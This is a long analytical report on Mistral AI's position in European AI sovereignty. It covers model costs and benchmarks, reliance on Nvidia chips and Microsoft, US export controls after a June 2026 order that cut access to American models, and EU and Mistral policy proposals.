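Large 4 isn't cheap in this sense. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) judged its running cost the preview's biggest flaw. The final version halved the cost of an index task, from $4.21 to $2.06, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 55. Even Opus 5.5, at its lowest effort setting, costs 98 cents and scores 35. A customer with hard tasks who wants to save money would do better with an American model. Customers who choose Large 4 are paying for control and for fewer refusals in security work.

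Mistral is right that a small model can do a great deal, but other companies offer small models too, and the best general-purpose example is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese open-weight model. In August Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reported that it had scored 52 on the version of the index then in use, one point behind models with 28 and 63 times as many parameters. Qwen's file is about 54 gigabytes, so the model fits on one large GPU. Mistral's Small 4 has 119 billion parameters and scored 27 in March on an earlier edition of the same index, according to a post by Artificial Analysis that the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduced.

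### A Chinese model on Mistral's platform

Since August, Mistral has sold access to a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, on its platform. It said it wanted to give customers freedom of choice, because companies now build AI systems from several models and should be able to use one from elsewhere without moving their work to another host. GLM-5.2 runs with the same regional controls and service commitments as Mistral's own models.

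A less flattering explanation is that Mistral had nothing as good to sell. ServerNews' *Концепция европейского ИИ-суверенитета Mistral AI включает создание 1 ГВт мощностей* (2026), a Russian trade report, has a headline about Mistral's plan for European sovereignty that ends with "... Chinese LLMs". Benchmark scores support this explanation. GLM-5.2 had 53 points on the Artificial Analysis index in August, about twice Small 4's score in March, and Large 4 was still two months away.

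The two explanations are compatible. Microsoft and Amazon sell competitors' models, and customers like having everything in one place. But Microsoft and Amazon mainly sell computing, whereas Nolan describes Mistral as the front-runner among Europe's few builders of frontier AI. A customer who runs GLM-5.2 on Mistral's servers gets European hosting and a Chinese model. Any European cloud company with enough GPUs could offer the same, since the model's weights are public.

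Mistral has since done better with Large 4. In the first Surge AI comparison, graders rated the Large 4 preview's code at 3.74 out of 5 and GLM-5.2's at 3.40. By then Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, which received 3.60 from the same graders and beats Large 4 by six points on the Intelligence Index.

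## Mistral's reliance on American chips and on Microsoft

GLM-5.2 is Chinese and Large 4 is French, but on Mistral's platform both run on American chips. The sales page for the company's computing service, Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, lists three types of GPU, all of them Nvidia's. Mistral has more choice in other parts of its supply chain:

| Layer | Who supplies Mistral | Substitutes | Rough time to switch |
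| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | AMD or Google (US), nothing comparable in Europe | Months to another American design, many years to a European one |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan), through Nvidia | Samsung or Intel | A year or more, and Nvidia would have to decide |
| Software for the chips | Nvidia | AMD's equivalent | Months |
| Data centre buildings | Operators in France and Sweden, one of them American | Other European operators | Months to years, depending on electricity |
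| Sales channels | Its own platform, Microsoft, Amazon | European cloud companies | Days to move a model, much longer to rebuild sales |
| Capital | American, European and Korean investors, mostly French banks | Other investors | One funding round |

The times are estimates. The quickest substitutes for Nvidia's chips are American too. Moving to AMD would help Mistral if Nvidia ran short of chips or raised its prices, but the US government could stop both companies from supplying Mistral by sending them the same letter.

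### Nvidia's chips and software

Four days before the June order, Lacroix told a *Fortune* conference in Aspen that "there is no equivalent in Europe". Gerut reports that he meant advanced AI chips in general, not only GPUs. He thought it was a bit early for Mistral, a three-year-old company, to design its own chip. Mistral talks to young European chip companies and would probably use a great European chip for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. But he called this "a longer game".

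Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make them. Mistral has no say in that arrangement. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan would cut the supply to both Mistral and its American competitors, so this weakness does little to change Mistral's position relative to theirs.

Programs reach an Nvidia GPU through CUDA, Nvidia's own software. Most AI developers use more general tools that also work with AMD's chips, so a customer that only wants to run a finished model could switch chips fairly easily. Training is harder to move because engineers tune the most demanding parts of the code to one type of chip and would have to repeat much of that work for another. Mistral also uses Slurm, an open-source program that assigns jobs to machines. Nvidia bought Slurm's main developer in December 2025, though anyone can keep using the code.

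Some of the assembly is moving to Europe. In June Nvidia wrote that the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn would build and test systems with its new Vera Rubin chips in the Czech Republic, and that the French company Bull would finish them in Angers. This may create jobs and shorten delivery times, but it doesn't give France control over the supply, because the chips would still be American technology subject to US export rules.

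### ASML as a shareholder and as leverage

The chip industry depends on one European company, ASML, which makes the only machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC needs these machines to produce Nvidia's most advanced GPUs. When ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, The Star's *Mistral emerges as Europe’s best AI hope* (2025) described the deal as an alliance between the region's two most vital AI firms. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, joined Mistral's strategic committee, according to Reuters' *ASML becomes biggest Mistral investor in boost to Europe's AI ambitions* (2025), and the two companies agreed to build Mistral's models into ASML's equipment.

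ASML's stake gives Mistral money, an industrial customer and a large European owner, but no chips, because ASML sells machines to chipmakers and has no GPUs to offer.

ASML matters more for the kind of leverage Mensch described to the National Assembly. If Washington stopped chip exports to Europe, Europe could in principle stop exports of the machines used to make them. Governments have already restricted ASML's sales for political reasons. Value the Markets' *ASML invests $1.5B in French AI startup Mistral, forming European tech alliance* notes that ASML is not allowed to sell its most advanced machines to China.

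The threat to withhold ASML's machines would be hard to use. TSMC could keep making chips on its existing machines for some time, so the effect on the US would be slow. The Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports, would have to agree, and ASML would lose some of its biggest customers, including Samsung, which led Mistral's latest funding round. ASML's machines also contain American parts, including a light source developed in San Diego, which gives Washington leverage over ASML. The threat could still deter a long ban on chips for all of Europe, but it would do much less to deter a letter that shuts off one model for 18 days.

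### The data centres near Paris and in Sweden

Mistral initially relied on Microsoft and other companies for computing power. It approved its own service, Mistral Compute, in April 2025, received its first racks of Nvidia chips that July, and took on its first outside customers in March 2026. Mistral can use the service's computing power to train its models and rent the rest to other companies.

The main site is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The loan Mistral took out in March for 13,800 GPUs there was to bring the site's powered capacity to 44 megawatts, according to Linklaters. Nvidia said in a June article that "18,000 NVIDIA GB200 systems" were already in operation. That figure probably covers two types of chip and includes the 13,800. A year earlier Nvidia had described a first phase of 18,000 GPUs of both types, and 44 megawatts would give 31,800 chips less than 1.4 kilowatts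 each, too little to run and cool them.

w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes a second site of 10 megawatts at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, which Mistral planned to have fully running in the third quarter of 2026. One day earlier, Digital Realty (2026), an American company that rents out data centre space, announced that it would host a 10-megawatt cluster for Mistral in the Paris area. The two are almost certainly the same. Digital Realty supplies the space and has no need to see what the computers are doing, so this link is much less sensitive than a cloud contract, but it does mean that part of the French infrastructure has an American landlord.

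BeBeez's *French AI firm Mistral signs $1.2bn deal to build EcoDataCenter facility* (2026) reports that Mistral will lease capacity at the Swedish site, in Borlänge, as part of a €1.2 billion investment, with the first buildings due to open in 2027. The Swedish company EcoDataCenter will design, build and run the buildings, according to Datacenter Forum, and they will hold Vera Rubin GPUs. Mealha wrote in September that the site was still under construction, so the 25-megawatt Swedish cluster that Mensch mentioned in May must have been elsewhere or not yet in use.

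Mistral wants 200 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2027 and 1,000 megawatts by 2030. The two French sites provide about 54 megawatts. Mensch said in September that in the long term Mistral would rely entirely on capacity it builds itself, and that the computing power it owns would "grow around 100% in the next five years". Taken literally, that would double capacity to about 108 megawatts, far below both targets. He may have meant 100% a year, which would give roughly 860 megawatts by 2030.

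Nvidia is also a partner in a separate 1.4-gigawatt campus in France that Mistral is working on with Bpifrance, a French public bank, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

### Paying for a gigawatt

The March loan was Mistral's first debt, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). Five of the seven lenders are French, and the others are the British bank HSBC and the Japanese bank MUFG. The loan is limited-recourse, so if Mistral defaults, the banks' claims fall mainly on the project and its equipment, not on the whole company. Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral, says some of the site's capacity "will notably be made available to Nvidia". Nvidia, already Mistral's supplier and shareholder, is therefore apparently also its customer.

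The loan also allows a rough estimate of the cost of the 2030 target, since it works out to about $60,000 per GPU, including installation. At the power used per chip in Bruyères-le-Châtel, a gigawatt would run roughly 400,000 GPUs, which would cost about $24 billion. Mistral's announced programme of €4 billion (about $4.6 billion) would buy chips for a little under 200 megawatts, close to the 2027 target. Newer chips will differ in price and power use, but most of the money for the gigawatt must still come from outside that programme.

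Mistral hopes to get some of it from its customers. On 11 August, Mistral AI (2026) introduced European Compute Units, which commit a company to buying computing from data centres that Mistral has mostly not built yet. The customer can later spend the units on any of Mistral's computing products. Buyers commit for about five years and cannot leave early, Lacroix said in an interview cited in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026).

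Long-term customer commitments help Mistral borrow. If a company promises to spend €10 million a year for five years, Mistral can show a bank €50 million of future income before it orders any chips, which gives the bank more reason to expect repayment. The customer gets a place in the queue for scarce computing capacity, but risks the data centre opening late or computing prices falling so far that it ends up overpaying.

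The first five buyers are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts. Stanciuc points out that ASML owns part of Mistral and that Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state, so their orders are weaker evidence of wider demand than orders from unconnected companies would be. CMA CGM already had a contract with Mistral in 2025. The five may still be reliable customers, since they could all presumably afford to pay. It is harder to judge from these buyers whether ordinary European companies will accept a five-year contract with no exit.

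Olivier Sichel, the chief executive of Caisse des Dépôts, welcomed the scheme and said it was imperative for Europe to innovate "without relying on foreign actors". The units cannot end that reliance on present plans, because they pay for time on Nvidia's chips. But they could make European ownership of the data centres more likely, which would keep more of the revenue in Europe and leave fewer American companies able to interrupt the service.

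Mistral depends less on American capital than on American chips. Much of its recent funding came from Europe and Samsung. An investor that refuses to join the next round makes growth more expensive but cannot switch off a model.

### Microsoft's agreements with Mistral

Microsoft and Mistral announced their first partnership on 26 February 2024, when Mistral was ten months old. Microsoft invested in the company and offered its models on the Azure cloud platform, where OpenAI had until then been the only outside developer of language models, according to Newsio's *Microsoft invests in Europe’s Mistral AI to expand beyond OpenAI* (2024). Coinspeaker's *Microsoft Invests in French Startup Mistral AI to Foster AI Innovation* adds that the deal gave Mistral access to Azure's supercomputers and that the companies planned to train specialised models together for customers such as European public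 services.

The announcement caused an outcry in the European Parliament, and French deputies worried about competition and sovereignty in cloud computing, according to Euractiv's *French MPs voice sovereignty, competition concerns after Microsoft-Mistral AI deal*. Microsoft reportedly invested €15 million, less than 1% of Mistral's value at the time, but a large cloud company can gain influence over a possible competitor without owning much of it, by supplying its computing and selling its products. The European Commission said it would examine the agreement but does not appear to have opened a formal case. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

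The agreement of 21 July 2026 is far larger, and the money flows in a different direction. According to the joint announcement by Microsoft and Mistral (2026), Microsoft will pay to use part of Mistral's GPU capacity in Europe for AI development and for its own cloud and AI services. The companies call this a "multibillion dollar commitment from Microsoft". Headlines described it as Microsoft funding Mistral's expansion, but it is a purchase of computing rather than an investment or a loan. Mistral will add thousands of Vera Rubin GPUs, which it buys from Nvidia.

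Microsoft also sells Mistral's Medium 3.5 and OCR 4 to its own customers, including for disconnected use. The announcement doesn't give the companies' shares of that revenue. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Dastin that the agreement included no new stake in Mistral (*Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). Its finance chief later confirmed to Landauro and Howcroft that Microsoft had stayed out of the September funding round. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, reads the lack of new shares as a careful answer to earlier concerns in Brussels.

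Mistral now depends on Microsoft more as a customer and distributor than as a supplier. This is safer for users of Mistral's own platform, because a supplier that left could take its machines with it, whereas if Microsoft left, Mistral would lose income and have spare GPUs. That loss could still be severe. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* notes that the companies have published neither the price nor the amount of computing, but "multibillion" implies at least $2 billion. Spread over five years, that would be $400 million a year, or two-fifths of the annual revenue Mistral hoped to reach by the end of 2026.

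Microsoft has also kept more freedom than the buyers of European Compute Units. It told the analyst Nick Patience that its commitment is tied to one generation of hardware rather than a fixed number of years. Patience compares Microsoft to an anchor tenant, the large shop whose lease persuades a bank to finance a shopping centre. Because Microsoft can leave when the hardware becomes outdated, its commitment helps more with getting the project started than with paying off its debts.

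### The case against the Microsoft deal

Days before the July announcement, Mistral repeated Mensch's warning about American companies buying up France's cheap electricity, and argued that France should keep it for European companies. *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) and *Mistral AI urges France to reserve cheap power for European AI firms* (Chang, 2026) both report the argument.

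According to Dastin, Microsoft's customers will use Mistral's data centres in France. An American company will therefore sell cloud services that run on French electricity, which is close to what Mistral had warned against, but Mistral owns the GPUs and collects rent for them. Mensch's reasoning about the value chain implies that this is better for Europe than selling only the power, though Microsoft keeps the customer and whatever it charges above the rent. Mistral also cannot train its next model on the GPUs that Microsoft uses.

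Patience instead criticizes the announcement for presenting Mistral as a natural choice for customers who care about sovereignty, when Microsoft treats it as one of several suppliers, alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, and chooses among them task by task. Microsoft has no particular reason to steer a hospital in Lyon towards Mistral's model if an American one earns Microsoft more money.

Dastin describes the French data centres as an alternative to infrastructure that Americans control. Americans don't control the buildings or the machines, but a customer who reaches them through Azure is as exposed to a US order to Microsoft as the Milan bank is to an order to its American cloud provider.

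Smith replies that the partnership combines American and European technology to provide "continuous and assured access", as Quartz (2026) also reports. In 2025 Microsoft promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their cloud services. Legal action could help over several months, but in June the models went offline the same evening. Smith's assurance is most convincing for disconnected systems.

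Mensch said that two-thirds of Mistral's customers already work with Microsoft and that the deal helps close Europe's infrastructure gap. Both points are reasonable. A European supplier that refused to sell through the channels European companies use would stay small and could not pay for its data centres. His reply explains why the deal is good for Mistral but leaves open how much control customers gain when they buy its models from Microsoft.

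### What US chip rules mean for EU countries

An EU company can currently buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in the EU without a US licence, unless its parent company is based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. US officials confirmed that exception on 31 May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The licence requirement for these companies dates from November 2023 and is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips through foreign subsidiaries (Quartz, 2026).

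US chip export rules nearly became much stricter. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a framework that divided the world into three tiers. 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* reports that the United States and 18 close allies would have faced few limits, while buyers in the second tier could have imported only about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, before they needed a licence. France and Sweden, where Mistral is building, were in the top tier, but Poland and Austria were not. The Trump administration scrapped the framework in May 2025, before it took effect, according to Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*. In March 2026 the Commerce Department called the framework "disastrous" and denied that it would revive it, but confirmed that it was preparing new rules.

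EU countries have good access to American chips, but they cannot count on keeping it. The US Commerce Department can change the terms for a single exporter without a public rule. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a private letter about sales to China and Russia, and the same kind of letter took Fable 5 offline four years later.

Since January 2026 the United States has also charged a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips that pass through the country to customers elsewhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Systems shipped from Taiwan to the Czech Republic and then to France should avoid the tariff because they never enter the United States.

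American rules can also apply to a chip after delivery. The November rule on supplying computing to Chinese companies applies wherever the data centre is. Mistral can presumably still offer GLM-5.2, because downloading a Chinese model doesn't supply any computing to the company that made it. But if Mistral wanted to rent a large cluster to Z.ai, the US government would have a say, even though Mistral is a French company and has already paid for the machines.

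### A ban on chips and a ban on access

Mistral cannot grow without American chips, so it is not independent, and Lacroix and Mensch don't claim that it is. It may still offer customers some sovereignty, because a ban on chip exports would affect them much more slowly than a ban on access to a model, which is the danger they saw in June.

| Time after the order | Ban on hosted access to an American model | Ban on new chips for Mistral |
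| --- | --- | --- |
| The same evening | Customers' requests fail | Customers notice nothing |
| One year | Customers have moved to other models | Existing services run, but new data centres have no chips |
| Four years | The model would be obsolete anyway | Old, partly worn-out chips run models that fall further behind |

Mistral can run the GPUs it has already installed without Nvidia approving each calculation, and Nvidia has publicly denied that its chips contain a kill switch. But a ban might also cover spare parts, repairs and software updates, in which case the machines would gradually wear out. If 5% of Mistral's 18,000 GPUs failed each year and the company couldn't replace them, about 14,700 would still work after four years.

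The delay would give governments four years to negotiate, Mistral time to move its software to other chips, and a court time to rule on the ban. Customers who run open weights on their own GPUs would have the same four years, since the order would not remove their machines either. The installed chips would probably become more valuable, because no new ones would be arriving in Europe.

A long chip ban could hurt Mistral more than losing access to any American model. Mistral has built about 54 of its planned 1,000 megawatts, so a ban would stop roughly the other 95%. The Swedish buildings would have no Vera Rubin chips. Mistral could not deliver the added capacity that Microsoft and the buyers of European Compute Units are counting on, and it might still owe rent on empty buildings. It would also have too few GPUs for both training and experiments, so its models would fall further behind each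 year.

Washington also has less reason to impose such a ban. Stopping chips for the whole EU would cost Nvidia billions in sales and leave American cloud companies unable to expand their European data centres. Targeting Mistral alone would cost less, and could be done by adding it to the list of foreign firms that American suppliers need a licence to serve. The Microsoft deal gives Mistral some protection, because a ban would also deprive Microsoft of computing it has agreed to pay for. Mensch calls this kind of mutual dependence leverage, though Microsoft can reduce it when the current chips become outdated.

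A chip ban would first affect the customers Nolan worries about most. French civil servants could keep summarising documents with an old model for years, but a cybersecurity agency waiting for a European model as good as Mythos needs Mistral to keep growing, which for now requires more American chips.

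## Other ways for Europe to guard against losing access

Using Mistral is one way to guard against another order like the one in June. European companies could also design their software to let them switch models at short notice, or run open-weight models from any country. Governments could negotiate guaranteed access to American models, back a European frontier lab, or train models with public money.

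| Remedy | Would it have helped in June 2026? | Cost | New dependence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software that can switch models | Yes for Fable 5 users, no for anyone who needed Mythos 5 | Engineers' time and regular tests | On whichever models are still available |
| Open-weight models run in Europe | Yes for most work | GPUs and staff, or a European host | On the developers, mostly Chinese, for the next version |
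| Guaranteed access to American models | A contract, no; a treaty, possibly | Cheap energy, permits and tax breaks | Even more on the United States |
| A European frontier laboratory | Only if it had already matched Mythos | Probably over $100 billion | On one company, its home government and Nvidia |
| Publicly funded European models | No, because none was good enough | As much, if they aim for the frontier | On public budgets and Nvidia |

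Companies can arrange the first two themselves within months. The others need governments to act, and guaranteed access also needs Washington's consent.

### Switching between models

A company can make it easier to switch AI suppliers by putting a layer of its own software between its programs and the supplier. The programs send their requests to this layer, which translates them into the format of whichever model the company has chosen. If the supplier goes offline, an engineer can change one setting instead of rewriting every program.

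Building the layer is easier than getting a replacement model to work well, because two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) advises teams to write instructions and tests that don't depend on one supplier, and to choose in advance a replacement model they could run themselves in an emergency. Suppose a bank tests both models on 200 pieces of code with known flaws, and its usual model finds 160 of the flaws while the replacement finds 130. The bank then knows how much worse its checks would be during an outage, and can plan which code changes to delay.

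Nolan remarked that companies were moving faster towards systems of this kind, but there are few other reports of what they did after June. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer replaced Mistral's models with the Chinese open-weight model families Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. This is a single second-hand case, but it suggests that companies that learn to switch away from American suppliers can switch away from Mistral just as easily.

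Switching to another model would have been enough for Fable 5 users in June, but security teams that wanted Mythos 5 had no comparable alternative.

Cornelißen also argues that buyers often lock themselves in to one supplier when they sign a contract. A tender that names a particular product, or a contract without an exit clause, has this effect whatever the customer's engineers do later. Avoiding such terms costs very little and helps as much against a price rise as against a government order.

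### Open-weight models from any country

The June order could not have stopped a European company from running an open-weight model on its own machines, wherever the model's developer was based. A company that needed a substitute that evening could have used a Chinese model such as Kimi K2.7 without waiting for a European one.

Mensch's objection concerns the next version. He wrote in an October essay that "dependence on others, even on their openness, is still dependence." Whoever trains a model decides when to publish the next one, and under what licence. Cornelißen agrees, and points out that the licences of Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, contain conditions that their developers can change in the next release. But the same was true of Mistral, which presented Large 4 without naming a licence, so its users had to wait to learn the terms.

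Relying on developers to release weights is less risky than relying on hosted access, because users can keep running the models they already have if a developer stops publishing. The risk also falls as more developers publish. If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from releasing weights, Mistral's Large 4 would be one of the few good alternatives for European users. Mistral therefore gives some protection even to companies that never pay it.

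### Guaranteed access to American models

A contract with an American AI company would not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers. Microsoft has pledged to fight such orders in court, but that would take too long. To be useful, a promise would have to come from the US government.

In the second letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department exempted a list of trusted organisations, all of them American. A treaty could put European hospitals and grid operators on such a list in advance, so that Washington would have to break an agreement with its allies to cut them off. It might still do so, since governments usually reserve the right to set trade commitments aside for national security, the reason Washington gave in June.

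Europe would have to offer something in return for access to frontier models. *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that a group of AI experts published on 11 June, the day before the order, depicts a Europe that becomes poor and irrelevant because it missed out on AI. Forsdick opened *Fortune's* Europe issue with this warning. The economist Caffarra (2026) writes in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* that the group wants Europe to attract the large American cloud companies with permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for that access. The policy writer Anton Leicht has proposed a variant in which Europe combines its industrial data and expertise with American models.

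Caffarra calls this a recipe for further capture. A second essay, *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), objects above all to the idea that Europe should give up almost anything for access. The objection is stronger for data than for electricity. A data centre needs power every day, so Europe would keep some influence over its American owner. But once a model has learned from a factory's records, the factory cannot take them back, so Europe would have given away its leverage at the start.

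### The dispute over giving up frontier models

Some Europeans would accept dependence on foreign models and concentrate on using them well. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in her State of the Union address that Europe need not develop frontier technology to "draw the greatest value from it". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the message was that European AI was "essential to Europe's future independence". According to Huxiu, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who advises the Commission on AI, argued the same month that Europe should put its effort into productivity.

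Max Junestrand, the chief executive of the Swedish company Legora, went further six days after the speech. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legora's CEO says a European frontier lab is wishful thinking*, reports his view that Europe should put no effort into a frontier laboratory and could lead the world in applications instead. Legora makes AI tools for lawyers and buys all its models from American laboratories, so Junestrand would gain if Europe spent its money on applications. But European customers have spent the past year waiting longer than Americans for the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said "Absolutely" when asked whether this puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

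Europe can build good models without matching the leaders' spending, so it could give up the race for first place and still train its own. The main argument for giving up is cost. According to Huxiu's summary, a generation of frontier models costs hundreds of millions of euros, the next will cost billions, and Europe has neither the money nor the computing power. But Mistral used roughly 5.5 million GPU-hours to train Large 4, which would cost under $20 million at an assumed price of $3 an hour. Salaries and failed experiments add a great deal to that.

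*Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, by the consultant and author Caudron, also argues that Europe need not fear being left behind, because no superpower could use AI to dominate others without bringing down the whole world order. June provided a small-scale counterexample, when Washington withheld two models from its allies for 18 days without causing such a collapse. Caudron wants Europe to run a "marathon" towards the best use of AI, with the most useful models rather than the most powerful ones.

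Mensch answered on 15 October with an essay called "Build or surrender". *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a fundamental mistake" to leave frontier models to the United States and China. Europe had already built applications on other people's platforms with the internet, and its companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. He argued that AI would be worse because nobody owns the internet's basic protocols, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise its price, restrict its uses or withdraw it. Five days later he told a talk show that a Europe without frontier models would get "leftovers" and have a "big trade balance problem".

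Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agreed that Europe needs its own models and "the whole value chain of AI". He gave the example of software engineering, where companies now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of salaries. Without European models, that money goes to the United States.

Both men also have commercial interests at stake. Mistral plans to raise more capital and increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year. A sixfold increase on the capacity of its two French sites would bring it to about 320 megawatts, well above its earlier target for the end of 2027.

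The €260 billion that European companies paid is also a weaker argument than it appears, because they presumably got something useful for most of it. A European alternative that cost more or worked less well could have left them poorer.

Mensch and Kutylowski are more persuasive about skills. Huxiu points out that frontier laboratories attract researchers and startups, and that the most important training know-how stays at a company's headquarters. If Europe disbanded its only team with that know-how and Chinese companies then stopped publishing weights, Europe could not rebuild one in a few months. In Soares and Jahangir's report, Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, says Europe does not need to win the race to build the biggest models, but does need enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying AI. Mistral might provide that depth even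 if it remains some way behind the leaders.

### What a European frontier laboratory would take

Letters from Prometheus' spring 2026 essay *Mistral AI is Europe's Last Chance* makes the opposite proposal, that European countries jointly finance a 5-gigawatt data centre for Mistral by 2030. At the price Mistral paid for its GPUs near Paris, the chips alone would cost about $120 billion.

The essay also proposes that the EU encourage companies to buy from a European provider, and require governments to do so, until Mistral is dominant in Europe. In return, other countries could invest in the data centre. Mistral's dominance would create the problem that switching between models is supposed to solve, because many customers would have one supplier and little reason to prepare a second.

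Public money has so far gone into many small projects. *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (Kostanic, 2026) reports that 59 founders and scientists warned Brussels in an open letter that Europe is losing the AI race. One of them, Piotr Sankowski, blames national silos. Splitting the effort also slows training. If 35 countries equally shared the 3,800 GPUs that Mistral used for Large 4, each would have about 109, and training that takes two months on all 3,800 would take nearly six years. National models may still be worth having for small languages, but they could not have replaced Mythos in June.

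### What the EU and governments have done

The EU's main proposal, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), or CADA, dates from 3 June, nine days before the letter to Anthropic. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to it before it becomes law. Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still lists it as legislation in progress.

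| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Sum or size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud contract for the EU's own institutions | Commission chose four providers in April | €180 million |
| CADA | Proposal | Aims to triple EU data centre capacity in five to seven years |
| Revised Chips Act | Proposal | Would make direct EU investment in cross-border chip projects easier |
| AI gigafactories | EU programme | Five planned, each with more than 100,000 processors |
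| French AI plan | Government announced it on 16 June | €655 million |
| Campus near Paris with Bpifrance, MGX, Nvidia and Mistral | Joint venture, opening planned for 2028 | About €8.5 billion |

The two largest projects are small compared with frontier AI projects. Letters from Prometheus puts a gigafactory at 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts, so all five together would reach at most 1 gigawatt. At Mistral's price per GPU, the €8.5 billion for the Paris campus would pay for less than a third of the chips needed to use the campus's planned 1.4 gigawatts.

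CADA would speed up permits for data centres in special zones and require member states to assess the risks of relying on foreign providers, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. It would also set four levels of assurance for public buyers. According to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*, level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, level 2 requires proof of independence from non-EU countries, level 3 adds EU ownership, control and staff, and level 4 requires control of the full supply chain with no foreign interference.

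Under the proposal, public buyers would also consider open source first. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) calls this a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. The preference for open source could help Mistral's open-weight models, though perhaps not its proprietary ones.

American technology companies have the most to lose from the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. EU-based providers had about 29% of the European cloud market in 2017 and have lost share since, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The industry association CCIA calls the proposal discriminatory in its statement *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026). Other critics think it is too weak. Irion and Zuzanna Warso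 argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it is more likely to preserve the status quo, because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as a matter of information security rather than using public spending to build up European alternatives.

Even a strict version would have done little in June. CADA could move a ministry's files to a European cloud, but the ministry could run Fable 5 there only if Anthropic supplied the weights, and Washington could forbid that too. The European Commission's other plans are about using AI. Its *State of the Union 2026* (2026) promised initiatives in November for health, transport, food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. These could raise demand for Mistral's industrial models, but just as easily for American ones.

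### What Mistral asked for

In April 2026 Mistral AI published *European AI: A playbook to own it*, a policy paper with 22 measures. Most would help any European technology company, but several closely match Mistral's own business.

| Measures | What Mistral proposed | What Mistral would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | A four-year AI visa within 15 working days, 500 joint PhDs a year, more exchanges and research institutes, computing for students | Easier hiring, as for its European rivals |
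| 6–14 | Simpler digital rules, company filings valid across the EU, friendlier taxation of employee shares, more pension money for AI | Lower costs and more capital, as for other startups |
| **15, 17** | European AI for EU institutions, and a preference for European-controlled bidders in strategic sectors | **More public contracts** |
| 16, 18 | One EU portal for public tenders, and environmental reports from AI providers with over €500 million in revenue | Easier bidding, but also a reporting duty if it meets its revenue target |
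| **19** | Preference and tax credits for European AI infrastructure | **More customers for its data centres** |
| **20** | A levy on AI providers' revenue in return for protection from liability over training data | **Less risk of copyright lawsuits** |
| 21–22 | Shared company data and an archive of works in the public domain | More training data, as for other developers |

Measure 19 would help Mistral most as an owner of data centres. Companies that use certified European infrastructure would get back 20% of the cost in tax, or 30% if they are small or in a strategic sector. A manufacturer spending €10 million a year on Mistral's computing service could save €2 million. Training runs in the EU above a certain size would also have to use certified European infrastructure. Mistral also wants governments to commit in advance to buying computing capacity, much as its private customers now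 do with European Compute Units.

Measure 20 is the levy Mensch has proposed for the creative industries. It would apply to AI providers wherever they are based, and publishers could no longer sue them for training on material available on the web.

The preference in measure 17 has the greatest potential value, because Mistral puts public purchasing in the EU at €2 trillion a year. A bidder would qualify if it had its seat and substantial operations in the EU and no one outside the EU had decisive control over it. Mistral could therefore still qualify with its American and Korean shareholders, provided they remained in the minority and had no decisive veto. The European subsidiaries of Google and Microsoft would not qualify.

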